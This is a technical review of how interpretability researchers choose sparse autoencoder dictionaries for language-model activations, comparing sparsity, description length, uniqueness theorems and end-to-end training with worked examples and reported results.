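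Nobody knows the true L0 of a language model, but Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suggest estimating it from how much a dictionary's directions overlap, since mixing the same feature into many latents makes their directions more alike. On synthetic data, the average overlap was lowest at the true L0. On Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, the overlap rose sharply once L0 fell below about 200, and classifiers built from a few latents also worked best at around 200. Most public SAEs have an L0 below 100. They acknowledge that the curve can be nearly flat over a wide range, so the measure is more useful for ruling out bad values than for finding the best one.

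There may be no single best L0, because a value that is too high for one latent can be too low for another. Chanin and colleagues found that the cleanest first-letter latents in Gemma 2 2B came from SAEs with an L0 of about 25 to 50 in the earlier layers and 50 to 100 in the later ones, though the pattern varied from letter to letter. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso saw signs that some latents were cleaner at an L0 of 750 than at 200, while others were more mixed.

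### What each encoder can find

Two SAEs with the same L0 can find different concepts if their encoders differ. *Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) describes the common encoders in a shared framework. Each encoder multiplies the activation by a matrix and then, in the simplest cases, replaces the result with the nearest point in a permitted set. For ReLU, the set contains every code without negative numbers. TopK also requires that at most k numbers be nonzero.

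The encoder limits where a latent can fire. A ReLU latent fires on one side of a flat boundary, so it can isolate a concept only if a flat boundary separates that concept from the others. The same is true of JumpReLU, which sets a latent to zero unless it exceeds a learned threshold. A TopK latent fires when its score is among the k highest, so it fires in a region made of cones. Such regions suit concepts that differ in direction, but fixing k assumes that every concept needs the same number of latents.

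Hindupur and colleagues tested these assumptions on synthetic clusters of points, with each cluster standing for a concept. They scored latents by F1, which is 1 when a latent fires on every point in a cluster and no others, and lower when it misses points or fires on points outside the cluster. The best ReLU and JumpReLU latents scored 1 on a cluster that a flat boundary could separate, but at most 0.5 on a cluster closer to the origin that no flat boundary could separate. In another test, five clusters filled between 6 and 126 dimensions. TopK explained 80% of a cluster's variance only when k was larger than the cluster's number of dimensions, so no small k suited all five. ReLU and JumpReLU adjusted the number of active latents to the cluster.

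Hindupur and colleagues also designed an encoder, SpaDE, that activates latents according to how close the activation is to a set of learned points. It scored 1 on both clusters in the first test, but it assumes that distance separates concepts, and they don't claim it is best in general. They built these clusters to expose each encoder's weaknesses, but the encoders also differed on real activations, in a small transformer trained on an artificial grammar and in DINOv2, an image model.

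A researcher can define the sparsest dictionary without an encoder by searching every possible code, as classical sparse coding does. For the two groups of nine features, the 81 pairs would be sparser under that search, but the separate features are sparser with an encoder that fires for every pair present. The activations and both dictionaries are the same in each case, so the researcher can't use sparsity to choose between the dictionaries before choosing an encoder.

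## Digits and bits: choosing the shortest description

L0 does not penalize extra latents, so *Interpretability as Compression* (Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey, 2024) proposed counting bits instead. The description length is the number of bits needed to send a network's activations to someone who must rebuild them to within an agreed error. The message contains the dictionary, sent once, and a code for each activation. By this criterion, the best SAE is the one that stays within the error limit using the fewest bits. This applies the minimum description length principle, a long-established way of choosing between statistical models.

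### What a code costs

Suppose that L0 of the n latents are active on average, and that each active value takes B bits. Ayonrinde and colleagues put the cost of one activation at roughly this much or less:

L0 × (B + log₂ n)

It takes log₂ n bits to specify which of a dictionary's n latents is active. A sparser dictionary has fewer active latents per input (a lower L0), but it usually needs more latents in total to keep the error the same, which raises log₂ n.

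For a public GPT-2 SAE with 25,000 latents, an L0 of 65 and 7 bits per value, the formula gives 1,405 bits per token. Sending the activation's 768 numbers directly, also at 7 bits each, takes 5,376 bits. This comparison overstates the SAE's advantage because the SAE explains only 93% of the variance.

At the other extreme, each activation has its own latent. Ayonrinde and colleagues allow for every possible sequence of 128 tokens, so identifying one latent takes about 1,999 bits. They report 13,993 bits per token because they multiplied this by the 7 bits that encode the latent's value. Their formula adds the two numbers, which gives 2,006 bits, still more than the ordinary SAE needs.

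However, a memorising dictionary only needs latents for the activations that are actually in the data. With 8 billion tokens, identifying one latent takes about 33 bits, so the formula gives about 40 bits per token, far below 1,405. Most of the information is in the dictionary, which has to contain a complete activation for every token. Ayonrinde and colleagues don't count the dictionary's bits because you send it only once. This is reasonable for 25,000 latents, whose directions take about 154 million bits at 8 bits per number, or 0.02 bits per token over 8 billion tokens, but not for a dictionary that grows with the data. In a footnote to the forum version of *Interpretability as Compression*, they accept that their method can't always rule out such extreme solutions.

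### Latents that make sense separately

The shortest description may be unreadable. A powerful nonlinear decoder could compress activations further, but the meaning of each number in the code might then depend on all the others. A dictionary of 25,000 latents has over 300 million pairs, too many for anyone to study. Ayonrinde and colleagues therefore require "independent additivity", which means the explanation of several latents together is the sum of their separate explanations. A standard SAE decoder suits this requirement because each active latent adds its own vector to the result.

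The requirement also determines how they count bits, since the cost of a code becomes the sum of the costs of its latents. For a latent that is either on or off, and on with probability p, the average cost is its entropy:

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

A latent that is on half the time takes 1 bit per input to encode, and one that is on 10% of the time takes 0.47 bits.

By this count, merging features doesn't always shorten the description. Suppose that features A and B are each present on 10% of inputs. One dictionary has a latent for each. Another has three latents, for A alone, B alone and both together, which always gives it a lower L0. If A and B are independent, the two latents take 0.94 bits and the three take 0.95, so the description is shorter with the features kept separate. If A and B occur together on 5% of inputs instead of 1%, the three latents take only 0.86 bits,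 so adding the merged latent shortens the description.

### Strokes, fragments and whole digits

Ayonrinde and colleagues tried the method on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digit images. They trained SAEs with different dictionary sizes and values of L0, and compared those that reached a mean squared error of 0.015. They rounded the latent values as coarsely as they could without much effect on the error, which left about 5 bits per active value, then added up the latents' entropies.

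Small dictionaries with a high L0 learned small fragments of digits. Most of their bits encoded the values of the active latents, so the description length grew in proportion to L0. Large dictionaries with a low L0 learned latents close to whole digits from the dataset, and needed many bits to identify which latents were active. The shortest description came from a dictionary between these extremes, whose latents were longer strokes that several digits could share.

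Strokes seem a sensible way to divide up digits, but only judging by eye. The SAEs reconstructed images, not a network's activations, so the experiment can't show whether the shortest description matches what a network uses. The method allows a test closer to the network if the error limit is applied to the loss in the network's predictions instead of the reconstruction error.

The result also holds for only one error limit. In the discussion of the forum version, a reader asked whether one SAE could give the shorter description at a loose limit and another at a strict one. The reply was that this seemed likely, at least with a fixed number of bits per value, but that nobody had tested it rigorously. If the ranking does change, the researcher's choice of limit helps determine which dictionary is preferred.

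### Three ways to count the same objects

The choice of code matters too, as the three colours and three shapes from the previous section show. The table gives the average number of bits per object, assuming that each latent is either on or off and that all nine objects are equally common. It leaves out the bits needed to describe the dictionary.

| Code | Six latents (colours and shapes) | Nine latents (combinations) |
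|---|---|---|
| Name the set of active latents | 3.91 | 3.17 |
| Code each latent separately | 5.51 | 4.53 |
| Use the rule that each object has one colour and one shape | 3.17 | 3.17 |

In the first row, picking two latents from six takes log₂ 15, or 3.91 bits, because there are 15 possible pairs. Picking one from nine takes log₂ 9, or 3.17 bits. But six of the 15 pairs are two colours or two shapes, which never occur together. A code that leaves those pairs out has only nine to distinguish, so it also takes 3.17 bits, and the advantage of the combinations disappears.

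If you can work out each dictionary's code from the other's, a compression scheme that uses every regularity in the data needs the same number of bits for both codes. Any preference for one dictionary then comes from regularities that the scheme ignores, or from the number of bits needed to describe the dictionary itself.

The second row is the method that Ayonrinde and colleagues use. It gives the combinations a shorter description even though colour and shape are independent, because it codes each latent separately and so doesn't use the fact that exactly one colour and one shape are always present. This is the opposite of the result for A and B. Merging shortens the description only if enough combinations are added. Adding just a "blue square" latent to the original six lengthens it from 5.51 bits to 5.70, whereas L0 falls with every combination added.

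Counting the bits needed to store the dictionary would break the tie in the third row. With 768 dimensions and 8 bits per number, three extra directions take 18,432 bits, so the six-latent dictionary gives the shorter total description however many objects there are. In the first row, the nine-latent dictionary uses 0.74 fewer bits per object, which offsets its extra storage after about 25,000 objects. Ayonrinde and colleagues leave out the dictionary's bits for large datasets, which has little effect on the first row's comparison but leaves the third row tied.

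Whether description length favours absorption also depends on the code. In the earlier example, 20% of inputs had only the "starts with S" feature and another 5% had both it and "short". If you code each latent separately, the two correct latents take 1.10 bits per input and the absorbed version takes 1.01, so minimizing description length favours absorption here, just as maximizing sparsity does.

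Ayonrinde and colleagues suggest a different code for features that form a hierarchy, such as "animal" and "bird". The sender reports the bird latent's state only when the animal latent is active, because an inactive animal latent means the bird latent is inactive too. For "starts with S" and "short", this code shortens the description of the correct latents to 0.99 bits, below the 1.01 bits for the absorbed version. The SAE must have the hierarchy built in, so someone has to decide or learn which latents depend on which.

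Some dictionaries still tie under any of these ways of counting. For points spread evenly around a circle, rotating the dictionary leaves the distribution of latent values unchanged, so every rotation has the same entropy.

### One activation, two explanations

An activation can have several codes, which becomes a problem when researchers describe them in words. They usually do this by labelling each latent separately and listing the labels of the active ones.

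Suppose the vectors u, v and w from the first section are labeled "France", "food" and "cheese". The two codes for (2,1) then read as "France and food" (2u + v) and "France and cheese" (u + √2·w). They tie on reconstruction and L0, so we can't use either standard to choose between the two explanations.

The choice between the two codes would be harmless if the labels were perfect. Since w points midway between u and v, an accurate label for it would be something like "French food", and the two explanations would agree. With rough labels, the explanations can be quite different. The encoder's choice doesn't settle which code is better, because another encoder could choose differently. The sum of the latent values favours the second code, but it doesn't settle the question either, because it is only a substitute for counting latents.

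Description length breaks the tie by accounting for how unusual each value is. A value that occurs with probability p takes log₂(1/p) bits to encode. Suppose u equals 1 on one input in 8 and 2 on one in 64, v equals 1 on one in 16, and w equals √2 on one in 32. Ignoring the small number of bits needed to encode inactive latents, 2u + v takes 6 + 4 = 10 bits and u + √2·w takes 3 + 5 = 8. The second explanation is shorter, and exact ties should be rare.

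However, these probabilities come from codes that an encoder has already assigned. If an encoder always writes (2,1) as 2u + v, the value 2 becomes more common for u and therefore takes fewer bits. Two encoders could use different codes for the same activation, and each code could be the shorter one under its own encoder's probabilities.

### How much the coding language matters

The invariance theorem seems to limit how much the choice of code can matter. It concerns Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length of the shortest program that prints some data. This length depends on the programming language, but for any two general-purpose languages it differs by at most a constant c, whatever the data, because a program in one language can start with a fixed-length interpreter for the other. According to *A tutorial introduction to the minimum description length principle*, the choice of language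 is therefore not essential when there are enough data, but with small samples the result may depend on arbitrary details of syntax.

The choice between two dictionaries depends on the difference between their description lengths. Each length can change by up to c when the description language changes, so the difference can change by up to 2c. If one dictionary saves bits on every activation, its lead grows with the data and eventually exceeds 2c. If the dictionaries tie on every activation and differ only in the number of bits needed to state them, the lead stays the same however much data there is, and a change of language could reverse it.

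The mathematician Andrei Kolmogorov, quoted in *Is Randomness "Native" to Computer Science?* (2008), doubted that anyone could remove the constant "without explicit arbitrariness", but expected description lengths in reasonable languages to differ by at most hundreds of bits. This difference is small compared with the 18,432 bits for three directions, so the six-latent dictionary would probably be shorter in any reasonable language.

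But the theorem also covers unreasonable languages. *Towards a stable definition of Kolmogorov-Chaitin complexity* (2008) describes how to build a language in which a chosen string has a very short program, and *LT^2C^2* (2013) notes that for any sequence, some machine gives it minimal complexity. Similarly, a language could have a 25,000-latent dictionary as one built-in command. The constant could then be as large as the 154 million bits needed to write the dictionary out. Ruling out such a language requires a reason other than description length.

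The theorem does not cover the codes in the table, because none of them is a general-purpose language. Their description lengths differ by an amount that grows with the number of objects, rather than by a constant. For a million objects, the six-latent dictionary's lengths under the first and third codes differ by about 737,000 bits.

### Describing the whole network

Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026), in *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, apply description length to explanations of the network itself. They represent a network as a wiring diagram of components that each compute a function, and look for a simpler diagram that computes the same thing. The researcher limits how unfaithful an explanation may be, and the best explanation is the shortest one within that limit. In the strict version, an explanation must contain enough detail to rebuild each component's function,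 not just the network's output. This requirement ties the explanation more closely to the network's computation than a code for one layer's activations would be.

The description length can be split into two parts. The representation cost is the number of bits needed to state the wiring and the components. The interpretation cost is the difficulty of connecting the components to concepts a person already has, which varies from person to person. A simpler diagram shortens the overall description only if it reduces the representation cost by more than it increases the interpretation cost.

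Their worked example is a small linear classifier that takes 64 numbers and scores two animals and two colours. They allow 8 bits for each weight and 16 bits for each box or wire in the diagram. Describing the classifier as a single box requires 2,096 bits. A diagram in which the animal and colour scores share an intermediate step requires 1,824 bits, and cutting the connection between that step and the colour score reduces this to 1,744.

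Gauderis and colleagues say that the exact constants matter less than the direction of the result. The last diagram has fewer weights and parts than the second, so its description is shorter whatever the constants are. Whether it is also shorter than the single box's description depends on the constants, because the last diagram has nine boxes and wires instead of three. If each box or wire took 75 bits or more to describe, the single box would have the shorter description.

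The representation cost is much easier to compute than the interpretation cost. Gauderis and colleagues therefore suggest a code that gives shorter descriptions to structures that people are likely to find interpretable, such as sparse ones. They prove that if the code ranks models in the same order as their interpretation costs, any reduction in representation cost also shortens the overall description. The proof doesn't show how to find such a code, and they say that the one in their classifier example doesn't meet the condition.

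## A uniqueness theorem and its test on text embeddings

Sparsity and description length both leave some dictionaries tied, and both can favour a different dictionary when a researcher changes a setting. Mathematicians have instead looked for conditions under which only one sparse dictionary fits the data. If a network's activations met those conditions, researchers would need no further criterion to choose between dictionaries.

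### When a sparse code is unique

The easier case is a known dictionary D. Suppose that two codes z and z′, each with at most k nonzero values, produce the same activation. Then D(z − z′) = 0, and z − z′ has at most 2k nonzero values. The codes must therefore be identical unless some set of 2k dictionary directions contains one that is a weighted sum of the others.

No two of the directions u, v and w from the first section are parallel, so a code with one active latent is unique. But u + v − √2·w = 0, so a code with two active latents may not be unique, which is why (2,1) had more than one such code.

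Real activations are noisy, so nearly redundant directions cause trouble too. The restricted isometry property excludes them by requiring D to roughly preserve the length of every sparse code:

(1 − δ)‖z‖² ≤ ‖Dz‖² ≤ (1 + δ)‖z‖²

To guarantee unique codes with k active latents, this must hold for some δ below 1 and every z with up to 2k nonzero values. The left-hand inequality then ensures that two different codes can't produce the same activation. Random directions usually satisfy the condition if the space has enough dimensions, but nobody can check it directly for a large learned dictionary. With 4,096 latents and k = 40, there are about 10¹⁷⁰ sets of 80 directions to check.

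When the dictionary is unknown, the data must also be varied enough. If two features always appear together in the same proportion, no method can separate their directions. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, by Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, recounts that Hillar and Sommer (2015) and others proved that varied enough data determine both the dictionary and the codes. Those results apply only to comparisons between dictionaries of the same size with the same limit on active latents.

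### Stable directions with unstable codes

Trained SAEs may not satisfy restricted isometry. Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, prove that for some dictionaries, every encoder has an alternative that achieves the same error with different active latents. Their construction adds two directions to the plane of two existing ones. For example, take (1,0) and (0,1), and add (2,1)/√5 and (1,2)/√5. The vector (3,3) is the sum of the original directions, each multiplied by 3, and also the sum of the new ones, each multiplied by √5. Each code is exact and has two active latents with positive values, so a ReLU encoder would not remove the ambiguity. The theorem shows that such dictionaries exist, but not that SAEs learn them in practice.

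Nelson and colleagues propose a weaker, measurable condition, approximate restricted isometry, which applies only to combinations of latents that occur in the data. The inequality must hold for the set of latents active on either of two inputs. They measure how far a set departs from this condition with a quantity that amounts to the sum of the squared cosines between each direction and the others in the set, averaged over the directions. It is zero when all the directions are perpendicular.

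They then prove that if two SAEs satisfy the condition and both reconstruct almost every input accurately, their dictionaries and codes must be nearly the same, apart from order and sign. Any remaining differences vanish as the error goes to zero. The data must also be varied enough that no two latents always occur together and that the values of the active latents spread through a region instead of lying on a thin slice of it. Nelson and colleagues added this last requirement after acceptance, when they checked their work in the proof-checking language Lean and found that their original assumption was too weak.

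Their identifiable SAE (iSAE) modifies a TopK SAE by keeping the k scores with the largest absolute values, so latent values can be negative, and by adding a penalty for departing from approximate isometry. A second version, iSAE-ME, also computes each code in five steps instead of one. The table gives results for SAEs with 4,096 latents and k = 40 on Pythia 160M. One of them, AbsTopK, allows negative values but has no penalty. Code overlap is the number of latents active in both runs' codes for an input, divided by the number active in either.

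| SAE | Squared error | Average cosine between paired directions | Code overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.166 | 0.813 | 0.398 |
| AbsTopK | 0.177 | 0.873 | 0.631 |
| iSAE | 0.179 | 0.858 | 0.526 |
| iSAE-ME | 0.148 | 0.797 | 0.375 |

Allowing negative values produced the gain in stability on Pythia, and the isometry penalty reduced that gain. But the penalty helped on the image model DINOv2, where it raised the overlap from 0.524 to 0.585. The multi-step encoder had the lowest error on both models, but its codes were less stable than those of an ordinary TopK SAE, and no version improved both error and stability.

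The results were much better on synthetic data built from 4,096 random directions, where iSAE-ME had an error of 0.001 and a code overlap of 0.997, compared with 0.113 for TopK. A sparse dictionary had generated those data, and the error was close to the zero that the theorem requires. Nelson and colleagues think the gap on real activations is mostly due to training difficulties, and perhaps to dictionaries that are too small. It could also arise because no exact sparse dictionary exists for Pythia.

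### Atoms and their rivals

Peng and colleagues begin by postulating that one does exist:

f(x) = Az(x)

Here f(x) is the network's activation for the input x, A contains M directions, and z(x) is a code with at most K nonzero values, all positive. The paper calls these directions and their values atoms. M and K are properties of the network, whereas a researcher chooses an SAE's size n and its limit k on nonzero values. The postulate also requires A to satisfy a version of the lower bound in the restricted isometry property for codes with up to 2K nonzero values.

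The theorem also requires that, for every set of K atoms, the values those atoms take together do not fit into a finite number of lower-dimensional subspaces. When K = 2, every pair of atoms must occur together, and their values must not all lie on finitely many lines through the origin. Atoms that are only present or absent fail this condition, because their values when both are present are always (1,1).

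The coloured shapes from the section on sparsity do not meet this condition. No object is both blue and red, and every colour and shape has a strength of 1. One "blue square" latent could replace two because the strengths were equal. If they varied independently, a single direction could not reproduce both a strong blue with a weak square and a weak blue with a strong square.

Now consider a rival dictionary with n directions and at most k active latents, which also satisfies the isometry condition. Peng and colleagues call it efficient if any one of the following is true:

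- It has the same size and the same limit (n = M and k = K).
- It has a lower limit (k < K), whatever its size.
- It is smaller and has less than twice the limit (n < M and k < 2K).

Theorem 1 states that any efficient dictionary that reproduces every activation exactly must be the atomic dictionary with its entries reordered. Every exact dictionary must therefore sometimes use at least K latents, and one smaller than the atomic dictionary must sometimes use at least 2K.

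The proof starts with a set of K atoms. By richness, no finite collection of smaller subspaces contains all the activations that these atoms produce. The rival has only finitely many sets of k directions, so at least one of those sets must span the atoms' whole K-dimensional subspace, which is impossible if k is less than K.

If the rival has the same size and limit, each set of K atoms must span exactly the same subspace as some set of K rival directions. When two sets of atoms share only one atom, their subspaces meet along that atom's direction. The matching rival subspaces must meet along the same line, so the rival contains the atom too. Peng and colleagues rule out smaller rivals with a counting argument. If k is below 2K, they can pair every atom with its own rival direction, so the rival must have at least M directions.

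This result is much stronger than uniqueness at one size and sparsity, but it still depends on a preference for efficiency, because it does not exclude a rival with M or more directions that sometimes uses more than K latents. The richness condition is also an idealisation. Any finite set of inputs fails it when K is 2 or more, because a finite number of lines can cover all the points.

### Recovering the common atoms first

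A trained SAE is usually too small to contain every atom, and it reconstructs a particular dataset only approximately. Peng and colleagues therefore prove a second result, the recovery principle. Let p be the share of inputs on which an atom is active, and let T(n) be the sum of these shares over all atoms outside the n most common. An SAE with n latents recovers every atom for which

p ≥ C·T(n)

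where C is a constant that doesn't depend on n or M. As the SAE grows, T(n) shrinks, so it recovers the commonest atoms first and then rarer ones.

They explain this by comparing a dictionary of directions with a dictionary of words. Someone who often sees a tree beside a sidewalk might save space by inventing the word "sidewalktree". But describing a tree in a field would then take a second word meaning "no sidewalk". If trees and sidewalks often appear separately, having a word for each is better. The theorem therefore requires that, for any two atoms, each sometimes appears without the other. It also requires k = K, strengths that vary smoothly, and an SAE whose error is within a constant factor of the best possible.

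The guarantee covers only a small part of a dictionary. If the atom at rank i is active on a share of inputs proportional to 1/i², the guaranteed number of atoms grows like √n, so an SAE 32 times larger has only about 5.7 times as many guaranteed atoms. In simulations, SAEs recovered many more atoms than the guaranteed number.

The principle gives three predictions that researchers can test without knowing the atoms. Many latents in a small SAE should reappear in all larger ones. SAEs trained on different data should share latents for atoms that are common in both datasets. And a large enough SAE should contain both broad features and the narrower ones within them, even if splitting removed the broad ones from a medium-sized SAE.

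### Parents, children and a free direction

The last prediction needs a separate proof because a narrow "child" feature never appears without its broad "parent". Let the parent have value z₁ and direction a₁, and the child have value z₂ and direction a₂. For any λ of 0 or more:

z₁a₁ + z₂a₂ = (z₁ + λz₂)a₁ + z₂(a₂ − λa₁)

The right-hand side gives the same activation with the same number of active latents. Since z₂ is above zero only when z₁ is, both latents fire on the same inputs as before. The data therefore determine when the child latent fires, but not its direction. If a₁ and a₂ are perpendicular unit vectors, the cosine between the old and new child directions is 1/√(1 + λ²). When λ exceeds about 1.02, the cosine is below 0.7, and a comparison of directions would count the two child latents as different.

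A negative λ would give absorption. Peng and colleagues rule this out by assuming that the child's value can exceed the parent's. For any negative λ, the parent latent's new value, z₁ + λz₂, could then fall below zero on some inputs if the parent's value is small enough. In the "starts with S" example, both features always had the value 1, so λ could go as low as −1.

The training objective matters too. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (Dorrell, 2026) studies the best dictionaries under the standard penalty on the sum of latent values, without restricting the encoder. In such a dictionary, no latent fires only when another does, unless the two have the same direction. A parent latent and its child therefore can't coexist, whatever the dictionary's size.

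Dorrell also finds that adding latents leads to ever finer splitting, until each ray of data pointing away from the learned offset has its own latent. If two latents with different directions are active on a data point, replacing them with one latent aligned with the point lowers the sum of latent values, which standard SAEs penalize. TopK SAEs have no such penalty, so on the same activations, parent latents could reappear in large TopK SAEs but not in ideally trained standard SAEs.

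### Nine sizes and two models

Peng and colleagues tested their predictions on embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector for uses such as search. They used Google's gemini-embedding-2 (3,072 numbers per vector) and Nvidia's llama-embed-nemotron-8b (4,096). For each model, they trained TopK SAEs on about 90 million embeddings, with sizes doubling from 512 to 131,072 latents. The largest SAE had nearly 700 embeddings per latent, so it could not give each embedding its own latent.

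A latent counted as persistent if it had a one-to-one match with a cosine of at least 0.7 in every larger SAE. Of the 4,096 latents in a medium-sized SAE, 72.6% persisted for Gemini and 69.4% for Nemotron. Comparing the latents' values across texts instead of their directions gave 59.7% and 66.4%. Two Gemini SAEs of this size that differed only in their seed shared 87.0% of their directions, so even a perfectly persistent set of atoms would probably not have scored 100%.

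Common latents persisted more often than rare ones, as the recovery principle predicts. But training also has more examples to learn common latents from, which weakens this as evidence for the principle. Song and colleagues found the same pattern between seeds, where size was not a factor.

For the second prediction, Peng and colleagues trained SAEs with 16,384 latents on five mixtures of datasets. Between 26% and 59% of directions matched across pairs of mixtures. Some pairs shared data, but others did not, such as the pair that separated Wikipedia-based datasets from the rest. With principal component analysis, at most 15% of directions matched, and the median was 1%. This is a weak baseline, though, because components that explain similar amounts of variance can easily change direction when the data change.

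The third test used known hierarchies, such as first letters and two-letter prefixes, continents and countries, and the ranks of biological classification. For each category, Peng and colleagues chose the single latent that best identified it on one part of the data and scored that latent on the rest. The two largest sizes had the highest average scores at every level of each hierarchy.

Words starting with "a" show how a parent can disappear and return. For each prefix, the table gives the share of words on which Gemini's best "a" latent fired.

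| SAE size | "ah" | "ab" | "ap" | "as" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 100% | 96% | 88% | 99% |
| 2,048 | 100% | 24% | 34% | 39% |
| 131,072 | 100% | 95% | 93% | 98% |

In the SAE with 2,048 latents, "ab", "ap" and "as" each had its own latent, whose direction mixed the prefix's direction with the general "a" direction. The largest SAE had separate latents for these prefixes and one for "a".

Peng and colleagues explain the pattern with a family of three atoms: pet, cat and dog. An SAE with one latent for the family learns a blend of all three. With two latents, it learns "pet plus cat" and "pet plus dog", so no single latent fires for every pet. With three, it can learn each atom separately. However, if the atoms' strengths never vary and every pet is a cat or a dog, the two-latent version is exact and uses fewer active latents. A separate pet latent is useful only if the strengths vary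 or some pets are neither cats nor dogs, which is the kind of variety the theorem assumes.

### How much k explains

In the main experiment, k rose along with dictionary size, from 32 in the smaller SAEs to 128 in the two largest, so the effect of size was not isolated. When Peng and colleagues gave the smaller SAEs a k of 128, the dip in the score for "a" disappeared. They suggest that too small a k may be the main cause of splitting, which fits a theory that requires k = K. Because k changed too, the parent's return is not good evidence that larger dictionaries alone recover parents.

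The first prediction held up better. With k at 128, persistence among the 4,096 latents fell from 72.6% to 58.7% for Gemini and from 69.4% to 63.6% for Nemotron. Nobody knows the right k for either model, and we can't use persistence to confirm that a value is right. In simulations with a known K of 8, setting k far too low reduced the persistence of firing patterns more than that of directions. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's results also suggest that SAEs with too few active latents can all converge towards the same wrong mixtures.

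The 0.7 threshold is also loose for a theory of exact atoms, and the persistence test compares each larger SAE only with the small one, not with the other larger ones. Two larger SAEs could each contain a direction 45 degrees from the original, on opposite sides, which would make the two directions perpendicular. More reassuringly, when Peng and colleagues tested the second prediction by accepting a match only if neither latent had another candidate above 0.7, the range across datasets barely changed, from 26–59% to 25–57%. Crowded groups of similar directions therefore explain few of those matches.

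### Whether the atoms exist and are used

None of this establishes that atoms exist. Theorem 1 assumes the postulate, and Peng and colleagues acknowledge that a reader might take the theorem's strong conclusion as evidence against the postulate. For instance, activations spread evenly around a circle have infinitely many equally good dictionaries. The theorem doesn't apply to them because any three directions in a plane are linearly dependent, which violates the isometry condition. Peng and colleagues reply that curved shapes can also come from ordinary atoms whose values rise and fall together. For the 366 dates of the year, they recovered the curved arrangement from the values of twelve month-related latents, which they selected by inspection.

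Zhou and Klindt analyse where such a structure might come from in *Complete or Sparse* (2026). They study networks trained to classify inputs whose labels depend on a set of underlying variables. If the activation has enough dimensions, the best network represents the variables linearly in the part of the activation that its final layer reads. If the variables are also sparse and distinct enough, that part determines them uniquely. With too few dimensions, the best representation is generally nonlinear, so f(x) = Az(x) would fail for those variables. Zhou and Klindt consider the largest gap in their theory to be whether a true sparse process lies behind real data, which they call "perhaps a philosophical question".

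A dictionary can be unique without describing what the network uses. In the paper's setting, the training loss doesn't constrain the dimensions that the final layer ignores, so an SAE could find a unique and perfectly reproducible dictionary for structure that has no effect on the output.

The embedding experiments can't rule this out. Peng and colleagues compared directions and firing patterns, but did not change an embedding along a persistent direction and measure the effect. An embedding is also the model's final output, so there are no later layers for such a change to affect. Peng and colleagues name residual streams as a natural next place to test the theory. There, a researcher could remove a latent and measure how the network's predictions change.

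## GPT-2: matching the activations or matching the output

Researchers can judge a language model's dictionary by how closely the activations it rebuilds match the originals. They can also put the rebuilt activations back into the network, run the remaining layers, and judge the dictionary by how little the network's predictions change.

### Measuring fidelity

The two usual measures of reconstruction, squared error and the share of variance explained, depend only on the activations. The third measure is the rise in next-word loss when the rebuilt activation replaces the original. The loss on one token is −log p, where p is the probability the model gave the token that came next. Small rises can matter a lot. *Low-Rank Adapting Models for Sparse Autoencoders* (Chen, Engels and Tegmark, 2025) gives the example of an SAE that Gao and colleagues inserted into GPT-4. The resulting loss matched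 that of a model trained with only 10% of GPT-4's compute.

A small error in the activations can cause a large error in the predictions. Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, confirmed that replacing an activation with its SAE reconstruction changes GPT-2's predictions much more than replacing it with a random point at the same distance. Most of the gap closed when they chose random changes that followed the natural variation of the activations, although the result differed between layers. The effect of an error therefore depends on its direction as well as its size, and squared error measures only size.

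None of these measures is enough on its own to choose a dictionary. A layer's raw neurons, or any rotation of them, reconstruct every activation perfectly and leave the next-word loss unchanged. Researchers therefore compare fidelity at a fixed L0, but even that can mislead. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) built synthetic activations from 3,200 known directions in 100 dimensions and gave the SAEs the correct dictionary size and L0. When all features were equally common, three of the four SAE designs explained about 67% of the variance but found almost none of the directions (one found 3 of the 3,200). The fourth, TopK, found 99.9% of them, but only 43% when some features were much rarer than others.

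Reconstruction is also a poor guide to what a latent does. *A survey detection channel overrides the pixels in an astronomical foundation model* (2026) reports that reconstruction error did not predict which dictionaries had directions that would steer the model.

### Structure that the network never uses

Even perfect reconstruction may be the wrong aim. Activations are functions of the input, so they carry over patterns in the data, including some that the network has never learned to use. Features of the activations could be defined as the decomposition that gives the shortest description of each layer's activations, and features of the model as the decomposition that gives the simplest account of how each layer's features affect the next layer's. A method that uses only one layer's activations has no information about these effects.

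Suppose part of a network approximates x² for inputs between −2 and 2. Four neurons compute ReLU(x), ReLU(x − 1), ReLU(−x) and ReLU(−x − 1), and the next layer adds them with weights 1, 2, 1 and 2. The sum equals x² at whole numbers and is within 0.25 of it in between.

The inputs 1 and −1 produce the activations (1,0,0,0) and (0,0,1,0). These are perpendicular, so an SAE needs at least two latents to reconstruct both, one for positive inputs and one for negative. But the next layer receives only the activation's dot product with (1,2,1,2), which is 1 for both inputs. No activation points close to that direction (the cosine is never above 0.57).

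A dictionary with a single latent along (1,2,1,2) would leave the output unchanged. But it would miss 90% of the activation's squared length at x = 1 and 68% at x = 2, so anyone judging by reconstruction would reject it. In a network this small, the weights show which direction matters. A real layer may run thousands of such computations in overlapping sets of neurons, which makes the important directions much harder to find.

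Defenders of activation-based dictionaries reply that researchers can test a latent after finding it, by changing its value and observing the output. This can reveal that a latent has no effect. But a direction close to one the network uses will also have an effect, so passing the test doesn't show that a latent is the right unit.

Another reply is that the mismatch may not matter much. If a network uses "red" and "square" separately and the dictionary contains "red square", people still learn which concepts the network represents, and they can work out the rest by tracing the later computation. Critics answer that the same argument would justify using raw neurons equally well, since they lose no information either. If researchers need the later computation to find the right units, the dictionary hasn't identified them. The critics seem right about identifying the network's own units, though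 a readable dictionary can be worth having even if it doesn't identify them. The examples also show only that the failure is possible, not how often it happens in trained networks.

### One SAE, three losses

In *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024) trained an SAE by feeding its output into GPT-2 small, running the remaining layers with frozen weights, and adjusting the SAE based on the resulting predictions. They call this end-to-end training.

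They measured the change in predictions with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares two probability distributions P and Q over the possible next tokens t:

KL(P‖Q) = Σₜ P(t) log(P(t)/Q(t))

It is zero when the distributions are identical. Unlike next-word loss, it compares the probabilities of every possible token, not just the one that came next.

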